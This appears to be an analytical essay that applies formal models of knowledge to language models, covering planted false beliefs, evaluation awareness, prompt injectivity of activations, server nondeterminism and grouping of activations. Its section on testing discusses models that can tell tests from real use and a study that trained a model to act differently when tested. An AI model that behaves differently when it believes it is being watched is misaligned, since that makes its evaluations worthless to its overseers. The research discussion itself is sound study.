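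Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deep such changes go. They checked whether a model used the planted claim in tasks several steps removed from it, such as rough numerical estimates, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether linear probes found the claim represented the same way as things the model had learned from ordinary text. Claims planted through prompt instructions or direct edits to the weights did poorly. Claims planted through synthetic documents often passed, but those that contradicted basic facts about the world remained brittle, and the probes could tell them apart from genuine ones.

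No model can know a planted claim in the sense of K, because the claim is false. Both papers therefore use the term belief. The experiments matter for K because they show that runs in which someone plants text supporting a false claim are realistic. If a model learns a true claim from honest text, and the run set also contains a run in which the claim is false and someone has planted the same text, both runs lead to the same weights, so the model trained on honest text doesn't know the claim either. If the planted text is only similar, the weights will differ, and whether the model knows the claim depends on the view. The probe results suggest that this second case threatens knowledge of ordinary claims more than knowledge of absurd ones, since planting an absurd claim leaves a trace that a probe can find.

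### How a protocol and its setting generate the runs

It would be tedious to list every run, and analysts rarely do. Halpern and Moses identify a system with the set of runs that follow from a protocol and some assumptions about its surroundings, so that a statement such as "messages arrive within one round" is a statement about the run set. Halpern, in *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*, gives the construction. A protocol is a function that assigns to each local state an action, or a set of actions from which one is chosen. The setting has four parts:

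- a protocol for the environment, which fixes what the surroundings may do, such as lose a message
- the set of global states in which a run may start
- a transition function, which gives the effect of everyone's actions on the global state
- a set of admissible runs, which lets the analyst exclude odd cases, such as a line that loses the same message for ever.

A run belongs to the run set if it starts in a permitted state, every step results from actions the protocols allow, and the run is admissible. For a language model, the weights and the sampler define the protocol. The users, and any tools that return text to the model, belong to the environment. The transition function covers what the software does with each new token, including when it drops old ones. Because the sampler is random, the construction also gives each run a probability, as *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*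 notes for randomized protocols in general.

Halpern gives an example in which changing only the permitted starting states changes what an agent knows and does. The agent follows the rule "if you know that x is 0, add 1 to y". Its local state contains y but not x, and y starts at 0. If x may start at any natural number, the agent never knows that x is 0, so y stays at 0. If x must start at 0, the agent always knows that x is 0, so y goes up by 1 at every step.

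In this example, a change in the setting also changes what the agent does. This limits the law that shrinking the set of possible runs never removes knowledge of a ground fact. Halpern proves that when the protocol is fixed, a setting with fewer starting states and fewer admissible runs produces a subset of the original runs, so the law applies. If the agents act on what they know, the new runs need not be a subset of the old ones, so the law may not apply.

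The muddy children puzzle shows what can go wrong. Suppose the first and second of three children have mud on their foreheads. Their father says that at least one child is muddy, which leaves seven of the eight possible situations, and repeatedly asks whether anyone knows that their own forehead is muddy. At first nobody can say yes. The second child then reasons that she must be muddy, because if she were clean, the first child would have seen no mud and said yes. Suppose instead that the father says the first child is muddy. This leaves only four of those seven situations. But the first child now says yes at once whatever the others look like, so the second child learns nothing from the answer and never finds out that she is muddy.

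A language model with fixed weights computes the same function whatever the analyst assumes about its users, so narrowing the setting can't make it lose knowledge of a ground fact. If its developers retrain it for the narrower setting, they change the protocol, and the model is no longer guaranteed to keep that knowledge.

### Four run sets for one model

Suppose a taxi firm in Los Angeles takes bookings through a language model, and its software puts the firm's instructions at the start of every prompt. For simplicity, assume that each word is one token and that the model's view contains only the latest token, which is "Angeles". Does the model know that the previous token was "Los"? Does it know that the prompt began with the firm's instructions?

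The answers depend on which inputs the analyst lets the environment supply. The analyst could admit every string of tokens, natural text (whatever people have written), the traffic that the firm expects, or whatever a hostile customer could send.

| Run set | Knows that "Los" came before | Knows that the prompt opened with the firm's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All token strings | no | no |
| Natural text | no | no |
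| Expected traffic | yes | yes |
| Hostile customers | no | yes |

In natural text, "Angeles" nearly always follows "Los", but one mention of Port Angeles, a town in Washington State, is enough that seeing "Angeles" doesn't suffice for knowing that "Los" came before it. Hardly any pattern in natural text holds without exception, because people also post random characters, typing errors and computer output. K is therefore generally about the same whether the possible runs are natural text or all strings. The two sets of runs differ mainly in how probable each string is.

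The row for expected traffic assumes that the firm's customers never travel to Port Angeles. A hostile customer can type "Port Angeles" or anything else, but cannot remove the instructions the software inserted, so the model still knows how the prompt began. Whether it keeps this knowledge depends on what the analyst assumes the attacker can do. Someone who downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computer controls the entire prompt, and the last row then becomes the same as the first.

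The choice of possible runs doesn't affect knowledge of facts about the prompt if the view is exactly the whole prompt. It matters when the fact lies outside the view, either because the view has lost information or because the fact concerns the world beyond the prompt.

### Too many runs and too few

The three-input network outputs 1 exactly when a is 1. If the run set contains all eight inputs and the view is the output, the network knows a but not b or c. If we keep only the runs where c equals a, four remain, with inputs 000, 010, 101 and 111 (in the order a, b, c). The output equals c in all four, so the network now knows c as well, even though its output doesn't depend on c. It still doesn't know b, which can be 0 or 1 for either output.

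Halpern has a similar example with three processes in a row, each holding one bit, where the first must pass its bit along to the others. If all eight combinations of bits are possible, the third process does not know the first one's bit at the start, but if only the four combinations in which the first and third bits agree are possible, it knows that bit from looking at its own.

If a fifth run is added, with the input 001, the network still knows that c is 1 when the output is 1. When the output is 0, it no longer knows c, because 001 gives the same output as 000 and 010. If 001 could occur, this corrects the earlier result, in which the network seemed to know c only because the analyst had left that run out. Otherwise, adding the run is a mistake, because the network did know c.

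The first mistake is easy to make with logs. If an analyst takes the run set to be the prompts that the taxi firm received last month, every coincidence in those prompts counts as knowledge. For example, if only four customers mentioned a dog and all four paid in cash, then whenever a customer mentions a dog, the model counts as knowing that the customer will pay in cash.

Counting too many runs as possible leads to the opposite mistake, denying knowledge too readily. The classic illustration is the coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses analyse. Two generals on separate hills must attack together, and can communicate only by a messenger who may be lost or captured. One general sends "Let's attack at dawn", and the messenger arrives safely. The sender doesn't know this, because in another possible run the enemy catches the messenger. An acknowledgement would tell him, but then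 the second general would not know that the acknowledgement had arrived. However many messages get through, the generals never reach the common knowledge they need, and a protocol that guarantees they never attack alone also guarantees that they never attack. The possibility of a messenger failing is enough to prevent the attack, even when every messenger arrives. If the analyst leaves out the runs in which the messenger fails, the sender knows that his message has arrived once the hour the journey usually takes has passed.

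An examiner testing for deception will tend to find more of it if the run set is built from a narrow sample than if it includes every input. Suppose that the network displays "c is 0" on the input 101, and that its view is the output. The display is a bluff if all eight inputs are possible, but it counts as deception if only the four in which c equals a are possible, because the network then knows that c is 1.

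### Relevant alternatives

Philosophers have faced the same question about people. Dretske's *Epistemic Operators* (1970) describes a father who tells his son that the striped animals in a zoo pen are zebras. The father can see that they are not lions, but he could not tell them from mules that the zoo had painted with stripes. Dretske thinks the father still knows they are zebras, because knowledge requires him to rule out only the relevant alternatives, which are those that might have come about in the existing circumstances if the actual state of affairs had not. Stine (1976) agrees that, in normal circumstances and in an honest zoo, the visitor does not have to reject the hypothesis that the animals are disguised mules.

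A run set is a list of alternatives in this sense, so the analyst can use Dretske's criterion to decide which runs to include. In the earlier example, Lyon is the capital of France in one run and every text says Paris. If Paris were not the capital, newspapers and atlases would say so, and a worldwide agreement to lie is no more likely than a zoo passing off painted mules as zebras. The analyst can therefore leave that run out, and the network knows that Paris is the capital. The result is different for a claim about a small company that appears only in the company's own press releases. If the claim were false, the company might well publish it anyway. The run in which it does so is relevant, and a network that learned the claim from the press releases doesn't know it.

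Dretske held that the father can know the animals are zebras without knowing that they are not painted mules. K can't accommodate this, because being a zebra implies not being a mule, and K extends to whatever follows from what one knows. If the run set has no painted mules, the father knows there are none, in the same trivial way that the stone knew the capital of France. An analyst can avoid this by adding painted mules to the run set when someone asks about disguises, but then the father knows neither that the animals are zebras nor that they are not mules. Each answer holds only for its own run set, so combining them would be an error.

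The criterion also doesn't specify what counts as "the existing circumstances". The same weights may serve both a taxi firm and a public chat site. A prompt about painted mules is hardly a relevant alternative in the taxi firm's circumstances, but almost any prompt is relevant if the circumstances are those of everyone who uses the weights.

### Probability when some runs are rare

K treats a run that happens once in a million years the same as one that happens daily, which is why Port Angeles or a single pasted string can defeat a claim of knowledge. We could give the runs probabilities and ask for knowledge that p is at least 99% probable, but this requires a probability for everything that varies from run to run, and some things, such as a customer's decision to attack a system, have none.

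*Knowledge, Probability, and Adversaries* (Halpern and Tuttle, 1993) assigns the choices that have no probabilities to an adversary. Halpern and van der Meyden's work on encryption uses the same idea. This approach sorts the runs into cells within which every non-probabilistic choice is fixed and only random events differ. Each cell has its own probability distribution. At a given point, the probability of p is its conditional probability given the runs in the current cell that the agent cannot distinguish from the current run. For a small number α, the agent has probabilistic knowledge of p, written K^α p, if the probability of p is at least 1 − α at every point where the agent has the same view. Since the agent may not know which cell it is in, p must meet this threshold in every cell consistent with its view.

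Halpern and Tuttle explain probabilities in terms of bets, and show that the right ones depend on what the opponent knows. So even after the analyst has chosen the set of runs and the chance of each random event, "probably" can refer to several different probabilities.

### Does a model know that it is being tested?

This question matters in practice because a model that behaves well only when tested would make its tests worthless. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". In the formal account, the fact is "this prompt comes from a test" and the view is the exact prompt. The model knows the fact if no possible run with a real user contains the same prompt.

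If the run set contains only tests, the model knows that it is being tested, as would any object, even a stone. If the set also contains deployment, meaning real use, and the testers have copied their prompts from real users, the model cannot know, however capable it is. If the test prompt includes something that never occurs in deployment, such as the name of a company that the testers invented, the model knows, even if it draws no conclusion from the name. If a real user may type any string, the model never knows, because a real user could have typed the same prompt, as people do when they paste questions from published tests into chatbots.

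Probabilities give a more useful answer, although it depends on how common tests are. Suppose that a certain exam question makes up one in 10,000 of the test prompts and one in 10 million of the prompts from real users. If one prompt in 1,000 comes from a test, the probability that the model is being tested when it receives the question is

(0.001 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.001 × 0.0001 + 0.999 × 0.0000001) ≈ 0.50

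If one prompt in ten comes from a test, the same calculation gives 0.99. The developer decides the share of tests, which has no probability of its own, so the two cases belong in separate cells. If the model cannot tell from the prompt which cell is the actual one, it knows only that the probability is at least about one half.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models can tell tests from real use, which is different from knowledge defined over possible runs. The study collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to classify them. The results are given as AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83, and a simple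 human baseline reached 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents, where a model uses tools to carry out a task, than on ordinary chats.

If these 1,000 items are taken as the set of possible runs, and no item comes from both a test and real use, then every model that keeps the exact prompt knows the source of every item. The score of 0.83 measures how well a model can work out the source from the prompt, which is closer to algorithmic knowledge. The score also depends on the collection, because tests that resembled real use more closely would lower it without any change in the model. The models were also asked about the source, and adding that question changes the prompt, so they answered at a different point from the one at which they would simply be doing their task.

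The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic published with the model in 2025, reports that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated auditing program. Such a remark does not establish K, because the model might say the same thing to a real user with an unusual request. The absence of a remark is not evidence against K either, because K does not require one.

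Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, set up a case in which they chose the facts themselves. They trained a model further on documents stating that it adds type hints (Python type annotations) when it is being tested but not in deployment, and that a particular cue in the prompt always means a test. They then made the first statement true by training the model to write type hints in tests. The final model wrote more type hints in tests than in deployment. The researchers could make it behave as if it were deployed, even when the cue was present, by adding a fixed vector to its activations.

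If the cue appears only in tests in the run set, then whenever this model sees the cue, it knows that it is being tested. If one real user types the cue, the model no longer knows this, because K depends on where the cue can in fact occur. It will still write type hints, since its weights are the same and its behaviour follows what the documents stated about the cue.

Testers can try to keep a model from knowing that it is being tested by taking their prompts from real use. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes taking past conversations with users, removing the last reply and having a newer model write it again. These prompts occurred in deployment, but with the older model. In a long conversation, the prompt contains the older model's earlier replies, which the newer model is very unlikely to have written word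 for word. If only the newer model's own runs count as possible, such a prompt may occur only in tests, in which case the newer model knows that it is being tested. This problem doesn't arise when the testers replay only the user's opening message.

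## What happens if two activations count as the same only when they are identical?

The examples about testing used the exact prompt as the view, and two prompts are the same when they contain the same tokens in the same order. If the view is instead the last token's vector at some layer, the analyst needs a rule for when two vectors count as the same. With an exact view, they count as the same only if all their corresponding numbers are equal.

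Under this rule, a network can still know much of its prompt, even though many steps in a transformer lose information. Attention adds up contributions from different tokens, as in the example of two heads that write into the same entry. Layer normalization subtracts a vector's average from each of its entries, so two vectors that differ only by a constant added to every entry come out the same. But the vectors that a network actually processes come from prompts, and they form a finite set scattered through a continuous space, so no two of them need to differ in exactly the way that a step erases.

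### The injectivity theorem

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the last token's vector almost always identifies the whole prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues published the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Write r(s; θ) for the last token's vector at the final layer when the prompt is s and the weights are θ. Training starts from random weights and reaches the weights θ_T after T steps. Then, with probability one,

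if s ≠ s′, then r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

for all prompts s and s′ up to the model's maximum length. In other words, the function from prompts to vectors is injective. The probability concerns the random draw of the initial weights. Exceptions exist: if someone gives two words exactly the same starting vector by hand, prompts that differ only in those words collide, meaning that they lead to the same final vector. A random draw produces such weights with probability zero.

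The theorem has several conditions:

- The vocabulary is finite, and so is the maximum length of a prompt.
- Every operation in the network is real-analytic, which means that near any point a convergent power series gives its value. This covers softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities), layer normalization with a small positive constant under its square root, and smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU. It excludes ReLU, which has a kink at zero. All 18 model families and versions that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use smooth functions.
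- The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution.
- Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a step in the direction that reduces the prediction error, with step sizes between 0 and 1.
- Vectors have at least four entries, and each layer has at least one attention head.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the result to the other layers. For each layer, either almost all weights make the function injective or none do. None do for the vector that enters the first layer, since that vector depends only on the last token and perhaps its position.

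### Why random weights avoid collisions

The three-input network has the hidden value h = 4a + 2b + c. If we replace the weights 4, 2 and 1 with unknowns w₁, w₂ and w₃, the inputs 100 and 010 give the same h exactly when w₁ = w₂. The weights that satisfy this equation form a plane in three-dimensional weight space, and a plane has no volume. The 28 pairs of inputs give 13 such planes, so weights picked at random from a cube lie on none of them with probability one.

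Let s and s′ be two different prompts to a transformer with weights θ, and let D(θ) be the squared distance between the activations r(s; θ) and r(s′; θ). The prompts collide when D(θ) = 0. D is a real-analytic function of the weights because it is composed of real-analytic operations. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, where measure generalizes volume to any number of dimensions. So if at least one setting of the weights separates s from s′, the prompts collide only on a set of weights of measure zero.

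For two different prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that give the last token a different final vector in each. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, they set the weights inside all layers to zero, so each layer passes its vectors on unchanged. The last token's final vector is then its starting vector plus a vector for its position, and they choose these so that the two prompts give different results. If the prompts have the same length and the same last token, they switch off every attention head except one, and set that one so that the last token attends almost entirely to the first position where the prompts differ. They choose the starting vectors so that the token there contributes something in one prompt and nothing in the other. The other tokens still contribute a little, but Nikolaou and colleagues can make this contribution smaller than the difference.

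So each pair collides only on a set of measure zero. Because there are finitely many prompts, and therefore finitely many pairs, the union of their collision sets also has measure zero.

Training could undo this if a step mapped a whole region of weight settings into a collision set. A step replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the prediction error and η the step size. The determinant of the step's matrix of derivatives gives the factor by which the step stretches or shrinks volume near θ. This determinant is again real-analytic, so finding one setting where it isn't zero shows that it is nonzero almost everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues use the setting in which every weight is zero. They calculate that the determinant there equals (1 − η²‖w‖²)^d, where d is the number of entries in a vector and w is the difference between a uniform distribution over tokens and the distribution that the network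 should predict. The length ‖w‖ is always below 1, so the determinant is positive whenever η is below 1, which explains the condition on step sizes. After each step, the weights therefore still have a distribution with a density and lie outside the collision sets with probability one.

Under the theorem, two vectors count as different however close they are. Suppose training pushes the weight on b in the three-input network towards zero because b is useless for the task. The weight may end at 0.000001 but will not end at exactly 0. Two inputs that differ only in b then give values of h that differ by a millionth, and on the exact view the network still knows b.

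### The search for collisions

Since the theorem concerns ideal arithmetic, Nikolaou and colleagues also tested real models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token vectors for every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs. No pair was closer than 0.000001, a looser test than exact equality, in any model or layer. The table gives the smallest distances for four of the models.

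| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The distances grow with depth, but Von Strauss found that the vectors also get longer. When he divided the distances by the vectors' average length, the separation between the closest prompts was roughly the same from layer to layer, so the growth does not show that later layers separate prompts better.

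The closest pairs in Llama and Mistral were mostly pieces of Python code that differed only in blank lines at the end. To look harder for collisions, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose vectors lay closest to others, added every token in the vocabulary to each of them in turn, and compared the results. They put this at more than 343 billion pairs per model, for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, and found no collision. (The figure fits Gemma, whose vocabulary gives about 34 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts. GPT-2's vocabulary is much smaller.)

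In another of their tests, they took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and followed each with the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token is always "dog", yet the final vectors all differed, and the smallest distance between any two was 3.494 in Mistral. The vector therefore identifies the passage even though the passage makes no difference to the next token.

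Billions of pairs are still a tiny sample of all possible pairs. Gemma has 34 billion pairs of one-token prompts, and the number of pairs grows exponentially with prompt length. The tests make collisions between ordinary texts look very unlikely, but they provide little evidence about unusual strings.

### Rounding the weights and rounding the activations

Developers often save memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits, which is called quantization. The theorem does not cover quantization, because rounding is not real-analytic. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of Llama, Mistral and Phi to 8 and to 4 bits and again found no collisions. They write that quantization more than doubles the smallest distance. In their figures, this holds for all three models at 8 bits but only for Phi at 4 bits. For Llama, the smallest distance at the final layer was 1.274 without rounding,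 6.597 at 8 bits and 2.281 at 4 bits. The unrounded figure is also about twice the 0.620 from their main test, so modest differences between such minima probably mean little.

Rounding the weights changes the function the network computes, but the activations can still take a great many values. Rounding the activations directly reduces the number of different vectors. Von Strauss rounded the activations of models from the Llama and Qwen families. He computed them in the usual 16-bit format, then moved each number to the nearest of about 2^b evenly spaced levels, where b is 8 or 4. He counted two vectors as colliding only if they were identical in every bit. He found no collisions without this extra rounding or at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mainly in the deeper layers.

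He also derived a condition under which rounding is safe. If the levels are δ apart, rounding moves each entry by at most δ/2, so it moves a vector with d entries by at most √d · δ/2. Two vectors at distance m cannot meet if each moves by less than m/2. So no collision can occur when

δ < m/√d

where m is the smallest distance between any two of the vectors. For a vector with 4,096 entries, the levels must be less than m/64 apart. In his measurements, 8-bit rounding was consistent with this condition and 4-bit rounding violated it in the deeper layers, where the collisions appeared. On a view that consists of the 4-bit vector, the network does not know which of two colliding prompts it received. Such rounding is a crude form of grouping, which treats some different activations as the same state.

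### The exact view reduces to the prompt

Suppose that the weights are the same in every run and that the view is the exact last-token vector at a layer where the function is injective. Two points with the same prompt have the same vector, because the network computes the vector from the prompt. Two points with different prompts have different vectors, because the function is injective. The points therefore fall into the same groups as they would if the view were the prompt, which gives

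K p holds at a point if and only if p holds at every point of the run set with the same prompt.

The definition no longer depends on the activations. The layer the analyst examines makes no difference, and neither does whether or how the network uses the information. The theorem also holds before training, so by this definition a transformer with random weights knows exactly as much about its prompt as a trained one with the same architecture.

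Requiring activations to be identical gives odd results in a test for deception. Suppose a user pastes a long contract into the prompt and asks how many commas it contains. The correct count is 214, but the model answers 212. The prompt fixes the number, so on this view the model knows that there are 214 commas, and its answer counts as deception. The test would treat every miscount or misreading of the prompt as deception, even when it is an honest mistake.

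Using the outputs as the local state instead of the activations may not help. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small change extends the proof from vectors to output probabilities. If that is right, the exact probabilities for the next token also identify the prompt. In the Volvo B58 example, Gemma's "True" scores for "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" agreed to three decimals. If they differ in the tenth and the local state is the exact score, then the model did know that "Volvo Buses" was right.

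Under the exact view, the network also counts as knowing too much when the weights vary from run to run. Taking only the activations as the view was meant to stop the network from knowing the capital of France while it answers a question about soup. But if Paris newspapers and Lyon newspapers lead to different weights, those weights will probably give slightly different activations even for that question, and the network would then know the capital. The theorem does not cover this case because it compares two prompts under the same weights, but the same reasoning about thin sets makes an exact match unlikely.

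### Identical prompts can give different activations

The argument that the exact view reduces to the prompt assumed that the same prompt always gives the same vector, which is often false on a working server. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical account by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how this affects language models. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size affects how the processor divides long sums among its cores, and so the order in which it adds the numbers. The number of other people using the server can therefore change the activations for an unchanged prompt.

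An example with a machine that keeps only three significant digits shows the effect on knowledge. Prompt A makes the network add 1230, 4 and 4, and prompt B makes it add 1240, 1 and 1. The network adds from left to right when the server is busy, and adds the last two numbers first when the server is quiet.

| Prompt | Result on a busy server | Result on a quiet server |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1230 | 1240 |
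| B | 1240 | 1240 |

For prompt A on a busy server, the machine adds 1230 + 4 to get 1234, rounds it to 1230, and does the same with the second 4. On a quiet server, it adds the two 4s first, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. If the run set contains these four runs and the view is the exact result, the network knows that its prompt is A and that the server is busy when the result is 1230, and knows neither when the result is 1240. If the view were the prompt, the network would always know which prompt it had and never know how busy the server was, so neither view is finer than the other.

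In a real model, rounding differences are less likely to make two prompts indistinguishable, because vectors have thousands of entries. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that errors smaller than half the distance between the candidate vectors still allow exact recovery of the prompt. If the differences due to batch size stay within that limit, the exact vector identifies the prompt and also carries some information about the server's load. Suppose that a user asks whether the server is busy, and the model says no although it is. If this exact vector could have arisen only in a large batch, then on the exact view the model knew that the server was busy and its answer counts as deception, even if the network never used the digits that reveal the load.

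Those digits can affect what the model writes, which is a reason not to dismiss them as noise. Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times, with the software always choosing the most probable token, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 cases and "New York City" in 8. So the prompt does not determine the model's action even without random sampling, and by Moses's criterion a local state that consists of only the prompt leaves something out. The exact activations determine the next token and so meet the criterion, but if they are the local state, the model also counts as knowing something about the server's load. The analyst could instead treat the rounding as something the environment does to the model's calculations, and then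 the prompt is enough again.

The company also wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With it, all 1,000 replies were identical, and the activations again depended only on the prompt. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. So whether the model knows how busy its server is can depend on which program the operator has installed.

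### Ideal numbers, finite machines and hidden information

A defender of the exact view can reasonably object that the theorem is about ideal real numbers, because the same proof has a consequence that fails for 16-bit numbers. The separating weights in the proof can place the difference between two prompts in any entry of the final vector, so one entry alone almost surely identifies the whole prompt. This is possible with real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. But a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens, so some single-token prompts must share the same value in that entry.

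The whole vector fails in the same way, but only for longer prompts, because its size is fixed, like that of a recurrent network's state. In Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 entries of 16 bits, so from a length of 3,863 tokens there are more possible prompts than vectors, and the model accepts much longer prompts. At twice that length, almost every prompt must share its vector with another, so if the run set contains all token strings, the network does not know exactly which of them it has received. This counting argument does not show which prompts share a vector, and if the run set contains only texts that people might write, there may be no two that do. Using the activations of every token as the view avoids the problem, since that view is always equivalent to the prompt.

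Training does not fit the theorem's conditions exactly either. Von Strauss points out that weights in a computer lie on a finite grid, and that his result does not cover clipping (capping the size of weights or updates) or low-precision training. The restriction to finitely many prompts matters less, since a model with a maximum prompt length can receive only finitely many.

These limits show that exact activations can lose information about long prompts, but they don't make the resulting judgments about what the network knows more sensible. When two prompts share a vector, rounding is the cause, whether or not the difference between them matters to the task.

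The other objection is that information can be present but hard to use. Nikolaou and colleagues measure this difficulty with SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the vectors at one layer. It starts at the first position, tries candidate tokens until one produces the observed vector, then moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order took about 3,900 seconds. SipIt needs the weights and the vector at every position, though, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also distinguishes between injectivity, which guarantees a single correct answer, and the difficulty of computing that answer.

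The network itself does not run such a search. Its later layers apply fixed operations to the vector, and these may respond strongly to some differences and hardly at all to others. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) treats as an open question how the recoverable information relates to the directions in the vector that the model uses for prediction.

The objection is correct, but K on the exact view cannot take it into account, because K does not depend on how hard a fact is to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues infer from their theorem that when a probe fails to read something about the prompt from the vector, the information is still there. By the same reasoning, a successful probe does not establish that the network knows the fact in the sense of K, since on the exact view the network would have known it even if the probe had failed.

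## How can similar activations be grouped, and what does each way cost?

When K is applied to an exact view, every difference between activations counts toward what the network knows, however small. An analyst who finds this too generous has to treat some different activations as the same state. The three-input network is small enough to show the drawbacks of each way of doing this. Its hidden value h = 4a + 2b + c is the input read as a binary number, so it ranges from 0 for input 000 to 7 for input 111. All eight inputs are possible unless an example changes the run set.

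### Cells

The simplest method divides the possible activations into cells and takes the cell as the view. Suppose the cells are the pairs {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6, 7}. The two inputs in a pair differ only in c, so the network knows a and b at every input but never knows c. Each value of h belongs to exactly one cell, so indistinguishability is still an equivalence relation and all five S5 properties hold. The cell is a coarser view than h, so if the network knows a ground fact on the cells, it also knows that fact on the exact view.

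Moving the boundaries by one gives {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7}. The inputs 011 and 100 (values 3 and 4) now share a cell, although they differ in all three digits. At these two inputs the network does not know a, b or c, though it does know that a and b differ. At 000 and 111, which have cells to themselves, it knows all three. If the network drives a display that shows "a is 1" on the input 011, the display is deceptive with the original pairs and a bluff with the shifted ones, although the network is the same.

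In a language model, nearly all activations lie near a cell boundary, because a vector has thousands of entries and each entry has its own boundaries. Suppose that the cells come from rounding each of 4,096 entries to steps of width δ, and that two vectors differ by a thousandth of δ in every entry. If the position of each entry within its step is random, the chance that both vectors round to the same cell is 0.999 to the power 4,096, or about 1.7%. Yet two vectors in the same cell can be almost 64δ apart, which is a thousand times the distance between the first pair. Cells preserve the logic of K, but they don't treat similar activations alike.

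### Closeness

A more direct method is to call two points indistinguishable when their activations are at most some fixed distance apart. With a distance of 1, the small network knows a fact at h if the fact holds at whichever of h − 1, h and h + 1 exist. The table lists the inputs whose values the network knows under each method.

| Input | h | Pairs | Shifted pairs | At most 1 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
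| 000 | 0 | a, b | a, b, c | a, b |
| 001 | 1 | a, b | a | a |
| 010 | 2 | a, b | a | a |
| 011 | 3 | a, b | none | none |
| 100 | 4 | a, b | none | none |
| 101 | 5 | a, b | a | a |
| 110 | 6 | a, b | a | a |
| 111 | 7 | a, b | a, b, c | a, b |

The last column contains exactly the facts that appear in both of the previous two columns. This is because a value's two neighbours are its partner in the original pairs and its partner in the shifted pairs, so a fact holds at all the close values when it holds throughout both cells. Grouping by closeness therefore removes the arbitrary boundary, since a fact counts as known only if it is known under both placements of the boundary. In terms of group knowledge, the last column lists what everyone knows in a group of two agents, one with each set of cells.

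With this grouping, positive and negative introspection both fail. At 010 the network knows that a is 0, because a is 0 at every value it cannot rule out (1, 2 and 3). At 011 it doesn't know this, because it cannot rule out the value 4, where a is 1. The network at 010 cannot rule out being at 011, so it doesn't know that it knows that a is 0, and positive introspection fails. At 011 it cannot rule out being at 010, where it would know that a is 0, so it doesn't know that it doesn't know, and negative introspection fails.

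Distribution, generalization and truth still hold, because their proofs need nothing more than reflexivity, and closeness is reflexive. Closeness is also symmetric, which gives a weaker form of introspection in which, if p is true, the network knows that it doesn't know not-p. Each additional K requires the known statement to hold at more distant values. "The network knows that a is 0" holds at the values 0, 1 and 2. With two Ks the statement holds at 0 and 1, with three only at 0, and with four nowhere. An examiner who counts an assertion as deceptive only if the model knows that it knows the assertion is false therefore applies a stricter test than one who asks only whether it knows, whereas under S5 the two tests always agree.

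Closeness also depends on units. A network that computed 8a + 4b + 2c and compared the result with 8 would give the same output as the original on every input, but its hidden values would be 2 apart, so with a limit of 1 it would know everything about its input. Von Strauss found that the vectors in a transformer grow longer from layer to layer, so a single limit would be stricter in some layers than in others unless the analyst rescaled it.

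### Chaining

S5 holds again if the analyst also treats two points as indistinguishable whenever a chain of close points connects them. In the small network, 0 is close to 1, 1 to 2, and so on up to 7, so all eight inputs fall into one class. The network then knows only what holds at all eight points, as it did with the constant view. For the two agents, chaining replaces what everyone knows with what is common knowledge.

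Chaining works better when the activations form clusters with gaps between them. If the run set excludes 011 and 100, the remaining values are 0, 1, 2 and 5, 6, 7. No chain crosses the gap, so the network knows a at every input. If the analyst puts the two missing runs back, the network doesn't know a at any input, even 000. Unlike the other methods, chaining makes whether two points are indistinguishable depend on which other runs the analyst has admitted, as well as on the activations at those two points. A few unusual prompts can therefore join two large clusters that are otherwise separate.

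### Margins for error

Positive introspection fails when activations are grouped by closeness. Timothy Williamson thinks human knowledge has the same structure, so this failure may not be a defect in the method. In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* he describes a long line of people arranged by height and seen from a distance. Nobody can see a difference between neighbours, but anybody can see that the first person is taller than the last, so being indistinguishable by sight is not transitive.

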